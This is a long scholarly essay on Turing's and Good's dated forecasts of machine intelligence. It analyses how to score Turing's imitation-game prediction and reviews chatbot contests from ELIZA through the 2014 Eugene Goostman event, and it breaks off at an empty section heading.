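# Turing's and Good's dated forecasts of machine intelligence, 1950 to 1965, and how they turned out

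## Who made the forecasts and what they said

Alan Turing (1912–1954) and Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009) were British mathematicians who worked together on German ciphers in the Second World War and later wrote about whether machines could think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer could fool a good many questioners into taking it for a person in a short typed conversation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected that a machine far cleverer than any human being would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

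### Two codebreakers

Turing made his name before the war with the paper "On Computable Numbers" (1936–7). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* treats it as the founding work of modern computer science because it defined computation and set an absolute limit on what it could achieve. In September 1939 he went to Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, where he led Hut 8, the section working to break the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine.

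Good reported to Hut 8 on 27 May 1941 with a new Cambridge doctorate in pure mathematics and no graduate training in statistics. According to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he took a nap on the floor during his first night shift, and Turing would not speak to him until he showed the section a way to speed up its main statistical attack on the cipher. He then worked under Turing for two years. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces Good's lifelong Bayesian approach to statistics to that apprenticeship. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in.

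Hut 8 applied this every day. The codebreakers had a hypothesis H about how the Germans had set the machine, and an intercepted message as evidence E. They asked how much more probable the evidence would be if H were true than if it were false, and Turing put the answer on a scale whose unit he named the deciban:

decibans in favour of H = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

Here P(E | H) means the probability of seeing E if H is true. Evidence twice as probable if H is true as if H is false scores about 3 decibans. Three independent pieces of that strength score about 9, or a factor of eight. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the codebreakers could keep a running total as the evidence came in. Good devoted a chapter of his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) to the method but did not mention its wartime use there. Turing had read the book in draft.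 According to Zabell, Good first spoke openly of his work with Turing in 1976.

The two men kept talking about machines after the war. Good lectured in mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester University from 1945 to 1948, according to his curriculum vitae, Good (2004). Turing joined the Manchester computer group later. The Turing Digital Archive holds letters between them from the summer of 1948 on the number of neurons in the brain and on machine intelligence. In 1950 both spoke in a debate about chess-playing computers, printed as *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Good agreed with Turing that mobility alone was not enough to judge a position.

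By then Good had gone back to secret government work, where he stayed until 1959. When his forecast appeared, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, as recorded in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. According to a note in the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good finished the final version in May 1964. Turing died in 1954, long before either forecast came due, and Good lived more than eight years past his deadline.

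### The imitation game

Turing's paper opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". He argued that if those definitions came from common usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a question about a game, and called the new question closely related to the first and much less ambiguous.

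The first form of the game is played by three people, without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room questions them. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong verdict. If asked about the length of his hair, for example, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy, and noted that saying she is the real woman would not help, since the man can say the same.

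Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play, and he replaced the original question with this one. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's paper for the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), points out that the man–woman game supplies the error rate against which to score the machine. Some commentators have concluded that the computer must pretend to be a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper Turing gives the part of the second player to a man, and in a 1952 broadcast he described the machine as pretending to be a man. On the usual reading, which this account follows, the interrogator faces one computer and one human and has to tell which is which. This is now called the Turing test.

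In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator and the hidden players communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter. Turing wanted to draw a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. The interrogator may ask about anything but cannot demand a practical demonstration, so a machine is not penalised for its looks, just as a man is not penalised for being slower than an aeroplane. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. The witness, his term for a hidden player, declines to write the sonnet.

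The machine is allowed to give wrong answers, as the sum shows. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. The machine may also deny being a machine. The human witness must help the interrogator reach the right verdict.

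Turing restricted the game to digital computers because one with enough memory and speed can, given the right program, mimic any other machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Nobody therefore needs to build a special talking machine, and the question becomes whether some program would make an ordinary computer, suitably enlarged, play well. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders, having developed them largely by experiment, could not satisfactorily explain how they worked.

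### What winning would prove

People have argued ever since about what a good performance in the game would show. Turing himself raised the objection that the game may be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. Copeland concludes in his introduction that Turing was offering an arguably sufficient criterion for thinking, not a definition, since a machine could think and still lose.

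Others doubted that success in Turing's game would be enough to show that a machine thinks. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor whose 1949 lecture Turing quotes, held that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that nobody could know that anyone else thinks by that standard. He added that examiners already use something like his game, with one player left out, when they question a student aloud to find out whether he understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described an imaginary computer that looks up each reply in a gigantic table of every possible exchange. It would play perfectly, but few people would say that it thinks. Copeland replies that no such table could exist in the real world, and that the example would be an objection only if the game were meant to define thinking.

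These disputes are important to the philosophy of mind but have little bearing on Turing's forecast. He predicted how often interrogators would make the right identification, which can be counted without deciding what thinking is.

### The two sentences

Turing forecast in his 1950 paper that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of "making the right identification after five minutes of questioning". He also forecast how educated people would speak of machines by the end of the century. He presented both forecasts as beliefs. He argued that conjectures do no harm if the writer keeps them apart from proved facts, and that they suggest useful lines of research. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, said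 that Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, and remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

Good's forecast concerns a much stronger machine, an ultraintelligent one, which he defined as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, leading to runaway progress that he called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century", according to the transcription on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He had earlier guessed 1978, according to Open Philanthropy (2016). Most of the 1965 paper presents a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meaning, which Good hoped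 would help people design the machine.

Neither man had a working example of a machine that could hold a conversation. Since then, programmers have entered two kinds of program in versions of Turing's game. Chatbots, in the older sense that excludes language models, follow hand-written rules. They look for a keyword or pattern in what the interrogator types and return a reply that their programmers wrote for that case. Developers instead train a language model on very large amounts of writing until it can predict how a text is likely to continue, and it converses by continuing the conversation a little at a time. Turing's rules allow both kinds, since both run on digital computers. He also allowed machines that their builders cannot fully explain, which fits language models rather well.

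### What it takes to check a forecast

Checking a forecast requires knowing the event, the date, the probability the forecaster gave it, and the rule for deciding whether it happened. "It will probably rain soon" is nearly impossible to get wrong. "There is a 60 per cent chance of rain at the airport tomorrow" gives an event, a date and a probability, but it still needs a rule, such as that at least a fifth of a millimetre must collect in the airport's gauge between midnight and midnight. Without a rule, two honest people could disagree about whether a damp runway counts as rain. Forecasters call applying such a rule "resolving" the forecast, and they try to set the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

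Turing's forecast was more complete than Good's. He gave the event a number and suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics on their verdicts. But he did not say who counts as an average interrogator or how far "about fifty years" may stretch. The 70 per cent in his forecast is the interrogator's chance of being right, and he expressed his own confidence only as "I believe". Good set a firm date but put the probability only somewhere above one half, although he had once measured evidence in decibans. He gave no test for deciding whether a machine surpasses every person at everything the mind does.

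## How to turn Turing's sentence into something that can be checked

Anyone checking Turing's forecast first has to settle what each phrase means. Turing defined some of his terms in the pages leading up to the forecast. For the others, it makes sense to use the plainest reading that an outsider could verify.

### The deadline and the machine

The journal *Mind* printed the paper in October 1950, so "about fifty years" runs out around the end of 2000. Copeland argued in 2000 that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty, and that programmers might still succeed soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* answers that Turing went straight on to describe how people would speak "at the end of the century", so "about" cannot extend the deadline by much. That seems right, since "about fifty years" can reasonably cover a miss of three years but not one of twenty-five.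 The fairest deadline is 31 December 2000, the last day of the twentieth century, and a scorer should also record how late the event came if it missed that date.

Turing's phrase "possible to programme" is best checked by whether somebody has produced a program and demonstrated it. Turing explained that programming a machine to carry out an operation means putting the appropriate table of instructions into it, so "possible" might mean only that a suitable table exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Nobody could check that, because after any number of failures someone might still write a better program. Turing also raised this abstract question separately, when he asked whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the game, and he gave it no date, since a date makes sense only for what people are able to do.

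One program is enough to fulfil the forecast, provided its score isn't due to luck. Suppose that twenty programs would each win 20 per cent of their games in the long run, and that each plays twenty games. At least one of them will almost certainly win six or more, or 30 per cent, by luck. A tester who picks the best of many programs therefore has to test it again with new interrogators.

For the purpose of checking Turing's forecast, tricks count as part of the program. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing said that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A persona prompt, which tells a language model to play a particular kind of person, is such a trick. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects to recent tests in which researchers wrote elaborate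 instructions for a language model, on the grounds that they measure strategies of deception rather than the model's own ability to talk like a person. That may be a fair complaint about what the tests prove, but it does not affect the forecast.

A language model can count as a programmed computer even though nobody writes out its behaviour by hand, since Turing himself proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. A machine with far more storage than the 10⁹ binary digits in his sentence would show that the performance was possible, but not that he was right about how much storage it needed.

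### The interrogator and the clock

An "average interrogator" might be a typical member of the public rather than an expert, or the phrase might refer to the average of many people's verdicts. A tester can satisfy both readings by recruiting ordinary people and averaging their verdicts. Averaging also agrees with Turing's suggestion of compiling statistics on a number of interrogators.

The forecast leaves out experts, who may have ways of catching a machine that would not occur to anyone else. Robert French argued in 1990 that certain questions would always expose a machine. He thought English speakers would agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" a good one for a child's teddy bear, and would rate pens higher as weapons than grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Such judgements depend on a lifetime in a particular culture, which a machine has not had. The Stanford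 Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether people agree as much as French supposed, and adds that only a few expert interrogators would be likely to think of the method. The forecast does not cover those experts, so it could hold even if French was right about the questions.

An average interrogator is still trying to catch the machine. The 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that the program has to survive questioning by someone who knows that one of the two players is a machine. Stories of people who chatted with a program and never suspected it was one are therefore no evidence either way. The interrogator should also be average for the time of the test. People in 2000 knew far more about computers than people in 1950, so a machine that could fool only the public of 1950 would not have met a forecast about 2000.

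"Five minutes of questioning" most naturally means the whole interview, including typing and waiting. In a three-party test, where the interrogator questions one human and one machine and tries to pick out the human, that leaves about two and a half minutes for each witness. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness takes fifteen seconds to answer a chess problem and thirty to do a sum. At half a minute per exchange, the interrogator would have time for ten exchanges, five with each witness.

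Turing's forecast allows only five minutes of questioning, so a five-minute test follows it but a shorter one does not. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises a study whose conversations lasted two minutes, with four or five messages from each participant on average. A machine's success in such a short test cannot show that the forecast came true. Extra time ought to help the interrogator, so a machine that succeeds in a longer test has presumably more than met Turing's condition, while one that fails over half an hour might still have succeeded over five minutes.

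### What the 70 per cent measures

At the end of Turing's game, the interrogator must say which hidden player is which. An interrogator who guesses at random will be right half the time, so Turing's 70 per cent should be read on a scale from 50 to 100. At 70 per cent, interrogators still give more than twice as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so Turing was forecasting a machine that would often lose.

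The 70 per cent is the interrogator's maximum chance of making the right identification, not Turing's confidence in his forecast, to which he attached no number. The figure is also easy to reverse. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) quotes the sentence correctly but then restates it as a computer that should "win" the game with a likelihood of 70:30. Taken literally, that machine would pass for the human in 70 per cent of games, more than twice the 30 per cent that Turing's sentence requires.

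A more common mistake is to treat Turing's forecast as the pass mark of the Turing test. In *What Next?* (1999), a list of a dozen research goals for information technology, the computer scientist Jim Gray counted a computer as passing if it fooled the judge 30 per cent of the time. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) credited the same 30 per cent to Turing's "original proposal" and judged machine-written art criticism by it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), trace the 30 per cent target to the forecast.

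Turing's actual criterion was the comparison with the man–woman game. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, explains that the machine does well if it fools interrogators at least as often as the man does. If men fool the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, the machine must do so in at least 40, but if men succeed in only 10, then 10 is enough.

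Turing did not say how often judges are right in the man–woman game, so his criterion has no fixed pass mark. Gray's impression was that in practice they are right about 70 per cent of the time. If a proper experiment confirmed that, the forecast and the criterion would happen to set the same standard.

Others distinguish Turing's forecast from his test. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), by Bernardo Gonçalves, lists the forecast and the man–woman question separately among the questions Turing posed. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that the five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of a prediction, not the criterion.

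Many researchers prefer a threshold of 50 per cent wrong identifications, the level at which interrogators do no better than guessing. Jones and Bergen call it the better-justified baseline, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) adopts it for games with two hidden players because 30 per cent seems too low. It is the natural standard for a machine that nobody can tell from a person, but it would be an unfair test of Turing's forecast, since he predicted only that interrogators would be wrong three times in ten.

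### Turning verdicts into a rate

Turing's forecast is about the right-identification rate, R, the share of games in which the interrogator's verdict is correct. Testers usually publish a different number, and how to convert it to R depends on how they ran the game.

In a three-party test the interrogator is wrong exactly when he picks the machine as the human. If W is the win rate, the share of games in which that happens, then

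R = 1 − W

and R is at most 0.70 when W is at least 0.30. Chance is 0.50 on both scales. A win rate above 0.50 would mean that interrogators took the machine for the human more often than they recognised the real one.

In a two-party test the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing himself described a game of this kind in 1952. There are now two ways to be right, and both count. Let h be the share of human witnesses whom interrogators judge human, and m the share of machine witnesses whom they judge human. They are right about a human with frequency h and about a machine with frequency 1 − m. If half the witnesses are human, the overall rate is the average of the two:

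R = (h + 1 − m) / 2

Setting R at 0.70 or less gives h + 1 − m ≤ 1.40, and so

m ≥ h − 0.40

The machine's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the humans' scores. In the first two cases below, the machine fools 30 per cent of its judges.

| Humans judged human (h) | Machines judged human (m) | Right-identification rate (R) | At or below 70 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 30% | 68.5% | Yes |
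| 95% | 30% | 82.5% | No |
| 95% | 55% | 70% | Yes, just |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | Yes |

The headline "program fooled 30 per cent of the judges" fits both of the top rows. When judges recognise nearly every human, a machine has to fool more than half of them to reach Turing's level. But a value of h around two-thirds is quite realistic. In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged human witnesses to be human only 66 per cent of the time.

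The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. Judges who call every witness a machine are right half the time, so R falls to 50 per cent even though no machine has fooled anybody. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, recalls Turing's warning that jurors might say "machine" every time, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. A low R in a two-party test is good evidence that a machine imitates humans well only if the same judges can tell a human from some weaker program.

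The proportion of machines among the witnesses also affects the score. If nine witnesses in ten are machines, a judge who always says "machine" scores 90 per cent without asking a question. A scorer should therefore calculate h and m separately and give them equal weight.

These complications are one reason to trust three-party tests more, but the better reason is that Turing's forecast is about the imitation game, which he described in 1950 as having two hidden players. The formats may also differ in difficulty, since an interrogator who sees two witnesses side by side can compare them but has half as long with each. A two-party result is useful supporting evidence, but a good three-party test should outweigh it if they disagree.

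### Small samples and undecided verdicts

A tester observes some number of games, but the forecast is about the underlying chance, and luck separates the two. A confidence interval shows by how much. If a machine wins a share p of n games, the usual 95 per cent interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share. The formula is unreliable for small n, where statisticians prefer a refinement called the Wilson interval.

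*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) reports that Elbot, the chatbot that then held the record, had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators. That is 25 per cent, just below the 30 per cent that Turing's forecast requires, but 12 interrogators are too few to show that Elbot fell short. The Wilson interval runs from 9 to 53 per cent, so the result fits both a program that hardly ever fools anyone and one that interrogators cannot tell from a person. Had Elbot convinced 300 of 1,200, the interval would run from about 23 to 28 per cent, and one could say with some assurance that it fell short.

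A program should count as having reached Turing's level if the whole interval for R lies at or below 70 per cent, and as having missed it if the whole interval lies above. If the interval straddles 70 per cent, the test is inconclusive. By this rule, a machine needs about 40 wins in a three-party test of 100 games to clear 30 per cent. The burden of proof reasonably falls on the machine, because Turing predicted that somebody would succeed.

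The calculation assumes that the games are independent, and often they are not. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a harder game, in which a machine imitates one particular individual, and first measured how well people do at it in groups of three who knew one another. They caution that their intervals do not account for dependence within a group. Games are also dependent when one interrogator plays many of them. A hundred games with five interrogators provide rather little information about the average interrogator, because they sample only five people. Small samples are also weak evidence. In the same paper, interrogators preferred the machine to the author's own friends in 7 rounds out of 10, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

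The 50 per cent standard is harder to test. A tester has to show that interrogators do no better than chance, but a small enough experiment will miss almost any difference. Jones and Bergen raised this problem in 2023. Both of their studies included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and in 2024 they counted a pass for a language model only if the experiment was sensitive enough to show that interrogators could identify ELIZA as a machine more often than chance. Turing's 70 per cent threshold avoids this problem because a confidence interval can lie entirely above or below it.

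Turing's rules require the interrogator to decide, but a tester may allow "undecided" as an answer. Suppose interrogators are right in 60 games out of 100, wrong in 20 and undecided in 20. Turing's wording is "making the right identification", so on a literal reading only the 60 correct games count, R is 60 per cent, and the machine passes. If the scorer discards the undecided games, R is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, and the machine fails.

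The best compromise is to apply Turing's rules, under which interrogators with no idea would have had to guess and would have been right about half the time, which gives 70 per cent. This method is slightly generous to the machine, because people who say they cannot tell may still have a useful hunch. When the literal reading and discarding the undecided games give different results, as they do here, the test is too close to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another format, in which judges state probabilities, such as 75 per cent that A is the machine. These are easy to convert into verdicts, because the judge's verdict is whichever answer he thinks more likely.

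### "At least 100 years"

On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* dates the broadcasts to 14 and 23 January. Turing proposed that a jury question a hidden player who might be a person or a machine. The machine would pass only if its pretence was "reasonably convincing". Turing said it would be "at least 100 years", so 2052 or later, before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's words, "no questions barred".

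Fifteen months earlier, Turing had written of about fifty years. Either he had changed his mind or he was answering a harder question, and Proudfoot takes the second view. In IEEE Spectrum she calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century, and she cites the 1952 remark as his actual prediction. Copeland also compares the two statements and reads the later one as a more cautious prediction about an unrestricted version of the test.

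Turing's 1950 sentence limits the questioning to five minutes, assumes an average interrogator and allows the machine to lose seven games in ten. He had already described a version that was easier for the machine in a 1948 report. It was restricted to chess, and a poor player faced either another poor player or a person working through a program with pencil and paper. Turing said the player might find it quite difficult to tell which, and that he had already tried something like it. It would have been natural for him to expect a machine to pass the chess version at once, the five-minute conversation in about fifty years and the unrestricted test much later.

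Newman's phrase does not settle the matter, though. The 1950 game also barred no questions, and "any chance" sounds like less than Turing had forecast, because a machine that wins three games in ten surely stands some chance. The difference must come from what the phrase leaves unspecified, such as the length of the interview and the skill of the questioner.

Turing may have grown more careful, but his radio talk of May 1951 does not look like a retreat. The BBC producer Archibald Clow, after meeting him in 1950, reported a suspicion that an unfavourable reaction to the *Mind* paper was making him excessively cautious. But according to The Aperiodical (2018), a mathematics magazine, the one firm prediction in the 1951 talk was that by the end of the twentieth century computers would answer questions in a way that nobody could tell from a human being's.

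The magazine's paraphrase makes the dates harder to reconcile neatly, because it attaches the early one to a demanding standard. The 1952 remark was not a slip of the tongue, since the speakers read from a script that Turing had changed more than anyone else had.

Turing probably gave a later date in the discussion because the question was harder. The limits in the 1950 sentence are explicit, and he had repeated its date only eight months before the discussion was recorded. But the evidence is thin, and he never said how much longer or tougher the unrestricted interview would be. It is safer to treat the two statements as separate forecasts with separate dates than to use the second to excuse the first.

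The 1952 forecast, unlike the 1950 one, sets a minimum time, so a machine could prove it wrong at any point before 2052, but nobody can confirm it until then. A fair test would let interrogators ask anything for as long as they liked, and would compare how often they erred with how often interrogators err in the man–woman game. If a machine fooled them as often as men do in that game before January 2052, Turing would have been too pessimistic. On the loosest reading of "any chance", a machine would only need to win more than the occasional lucky game under those conditions to prove him wrong.

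## Checking Turing's forecast against chatbots, 1966 to 2014

In 1966, thirty-four years before Turing's deadline, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, the first program to become famous for holding a typed conversation. Most of the programs that took part in versions of Turing's game over the next half-century were more elaborate programs of the same kind.

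### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA ran on a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each, and stored no knowledge of the subjects its users brought up. When a user typed a line, the program looked for the keyword with the highest priority and then for a pattern that fitted the line. It cut the line up according to the pattern, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put one of the pieces into a sentence that Weizenbaum had written.

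If a user types "I am afraid the boss will sack me", the keyword is "I" and the pattern is "I am" followed by anything. ELIZA takes the words after "I am", changes "me" to "you", and adds them to the stored opening "How long have you been", so the user reads "How long have you been afraid the boss will sack you?" This sounds attentive, but "I am a teapot" would get "How long have you been a teapot?" Each pattern had several stored sentences, which the program used in turn. If it found no keyword, it returned a line such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

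ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can answer a statement with a question without knowing anything about the world, so a vague reply looks like technique rather than ignorance. Later programmers also chose characters whose bad answers would seem natural.

According to Salon (2003), ELIZA took only 200 lines of code and fooled people into thinking they were talking to an intelligent being. But those people were not trying to detect a machine, as Turing's interrogator is. In controlled tests since 2023, most interrogators have recognised ELIZA as a machine.

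PARRY, a chatbot that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, came closer to a real test. According to Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, it fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972. But the psychiatrists expected a real patient to give strange answers too, so imitating one was much easier than imitating an ordinary person. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a program could fool an average interrogator who can ask about anything.

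### The Loebner Prize

The first public contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the prize, and Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organised the contest. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, described the evening in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The restriction mentioned in the title was the contest's main weakness.

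The organisers did not believe any program could handle a free conversation, so they restricted each program and each hidden person to one subject, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays. They planned for ten judges to spend about fourteen minutes at each terminal. Referees checked that the judges kept to the subject and asked questions naturally, and the judges then ranked the terminals from most to least human.

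These limits gave the programs a large advantage. A programmer who works with keyword rules can prepare for the likely questions about wine, but not for every question a person might ask. The winner, PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its subject, which made almost any irrelevant reply acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it fooled half the judges. If that was five out of ten, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 24 to 76 per cent, so the result would have been weak evidence even without the restrictions.

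In 1995 the contest stopped limiting the subjects judges could ask about. The lecture slides *Can Machines Think?* reproduce some of the programs' answers. When a judge asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, a program replied "Earth is the third planet." In 2001 another judge asked a program for a joke and got "Are you trying to trick me?" Two turns later the program gave the same reply, and the judge pointed out the repetition.

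Many AI researchers thought the contest was a waste of time. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, offered $100 to the first person who could get Loebner to cancel what he called an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Under the rules, the contest would end once somebody won the grand prize, so Loebner declared Minsky a co-sponsor and said the prize was worth $100,100.

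By 2001 a program had to sound and look like a person to win the grand prize, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), and a smaller award went each year to the best program, regardless of quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that entrants aimed only at the smaller award and did not expect their methods to lead to a program that could pass Turing's test. Serious researchers mostly worked on other things. Salon (2003) quotes the philosopher James Moor, who said the test was not very useful to many of them because their projects "have nothing to do with human linguistic performance".

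Scoring was a problem too. At a contest in Guildford, nine judges each had five-minute conversations with ten machines and two people, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*, so a judge could have been right ten times out of twelve by calling every witness a machine.

### The contest of 2000

Moor organised the contest held at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, early in 2000. He had told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, that he was interested in the prize because of Turing's prediction for 2000 and wanted to compare it with reality (*Loebner competition to test computers*, 1999). The judges questioned six programs and four people for about fifteen minutes each. They gave verdicts after five minutes, the length of questioning in Turing's forecast, and again at the end.

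*College hosts computer IQ contest* (The Dartmouth, 2000) reports that the judges correctly told computers from people 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Turing had expected at most 70 per cent after five minutes. One effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down. Richard Wallace's program ALICE won the award for the best entry. Three of the four human witnesses were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge.

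Six of the ten witnesses were programs, so the right-identification rate needs recalculating with people and programs weighted equally. The recalculated rate is about 90 per cent. It is 92.5 per cent if the judges made all their mistakes about programs, taking them for people 15 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent if they made all their mistakes about people.

The average doesn't rule out one good program among five bad ones. The newspaper gave no separate figure for ALICE, but Moor's comments make it unlikely that the program did well. He said it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after five minutes, and that machines often missed the point of a question. If judges recognised nine people in ten as human, ALICE would have had to fool half of the judges to reach Turing's level.

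### Reading, Bletchley Park and the Royal Society

Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher then at the University of Reading, ran three larger events between 2008 and 2014. The first was also that year's Loebner contest. Judges talked to one witness at a time in the preliminary rounds, and in the final they questioned a person and a program side by side for five minutes, according to the summary of *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*. The side-by-side format was much closer to the game Turing described in 1950.

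No program fooled 30 per cent of the judges in 2008. The best score was Elbot's 3 judges out of 12, although Strickland (2008) noted in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* that all five finalists fooled at least one. Shah (2014), in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, gives the same 25 per cent to a different finalist, Eugene Goostman, and says that it reached 29.17 per cent at Bletchley Park in 2012. The 2012 event also compared the two formats, and it was harder for programs to fool a judge who could see a human witness at the same time.

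Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Its main author, Vladimir Veselov, said that the character could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything. The program relied on keywords and stock replies, as ELIZA had, but it took more control of the conversation. Gizmodo's *Why the Turing Test Is Bullshit* reproduces part of a 2012 conversation in which Eugene named the rapper Eminem as its favourite musician. The judge, delighted to share a favourite with Eugene, went on to pick the program over the human witness.

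The third event took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, ending on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges each questioned five pairs of witnesses, one person and one program in each pair, for five minutes a pair. That made 150 games, 30 for each of the five programs. The judges included computer scientists, students, journalists, a vet, an actor and a member of the House of Lords. They could ask about anything as long as they were polite.

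On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. According to its announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time, and Eugene "managed to convince 33%" of them that it was human. Elbot scored 27 per cent, and the other programs scored 20, 13 and 7 per cent.

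### What the thirty judges decided

Eugene fooled ten of thirty judges, or 33 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so its long-run rate could have been well below 30 per cent. A program that fools a quarter of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. Eugene was also the best of five programs, so luck is more likely to have raised its score than if it had been tested alone.

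The 33 per cent also does not mean what the announcement implied, because judges did not have to choose between the two witnesses in each pair. The organisers told them that one was a machine, but they could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure". *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints the ten conversations behind the claim and describes the verdicts. Six of the ten judges marked Eugene as human, and the other four were unsure. These verdicts and the paper's account of the remaining games make it possible to work out which witness each judge would have picked under Turing's rules.

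| Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the person | Judges | Implied choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 17 | Right |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 | Right |
| Unsure | Human | 2 | Right |
| Human | Human | 4 | None |
| Machine | Machine | 2 | None |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 | None |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 | Wrong |
| Human | Machine | 2 | Wrong |

Twenty judges leaned towards the right answer, three leaned towards the wrong one, and seven showed no preference. If the seven had been forced to guess and half had guessed wrongly, Eugene would have won 22 per cent of its games and the right-identification rate would have been 78 per cent. Eugene would have reached 33 per cent only if all seven had picked the program as the human.

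Warwick and Shah also mention a more generous count, in which a right identification means marking both witnesses correctly. By that count, 13 judges, or 43 per cent, failed to make a right identification. Warwick and Shah rejected this figure in favour of the 33 per cent, which they considered stricter. The interval around 43 per cent runs from 27 to 61, so even this count does not show that Eugene had reached Turing's level.

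### The critics and the organisers

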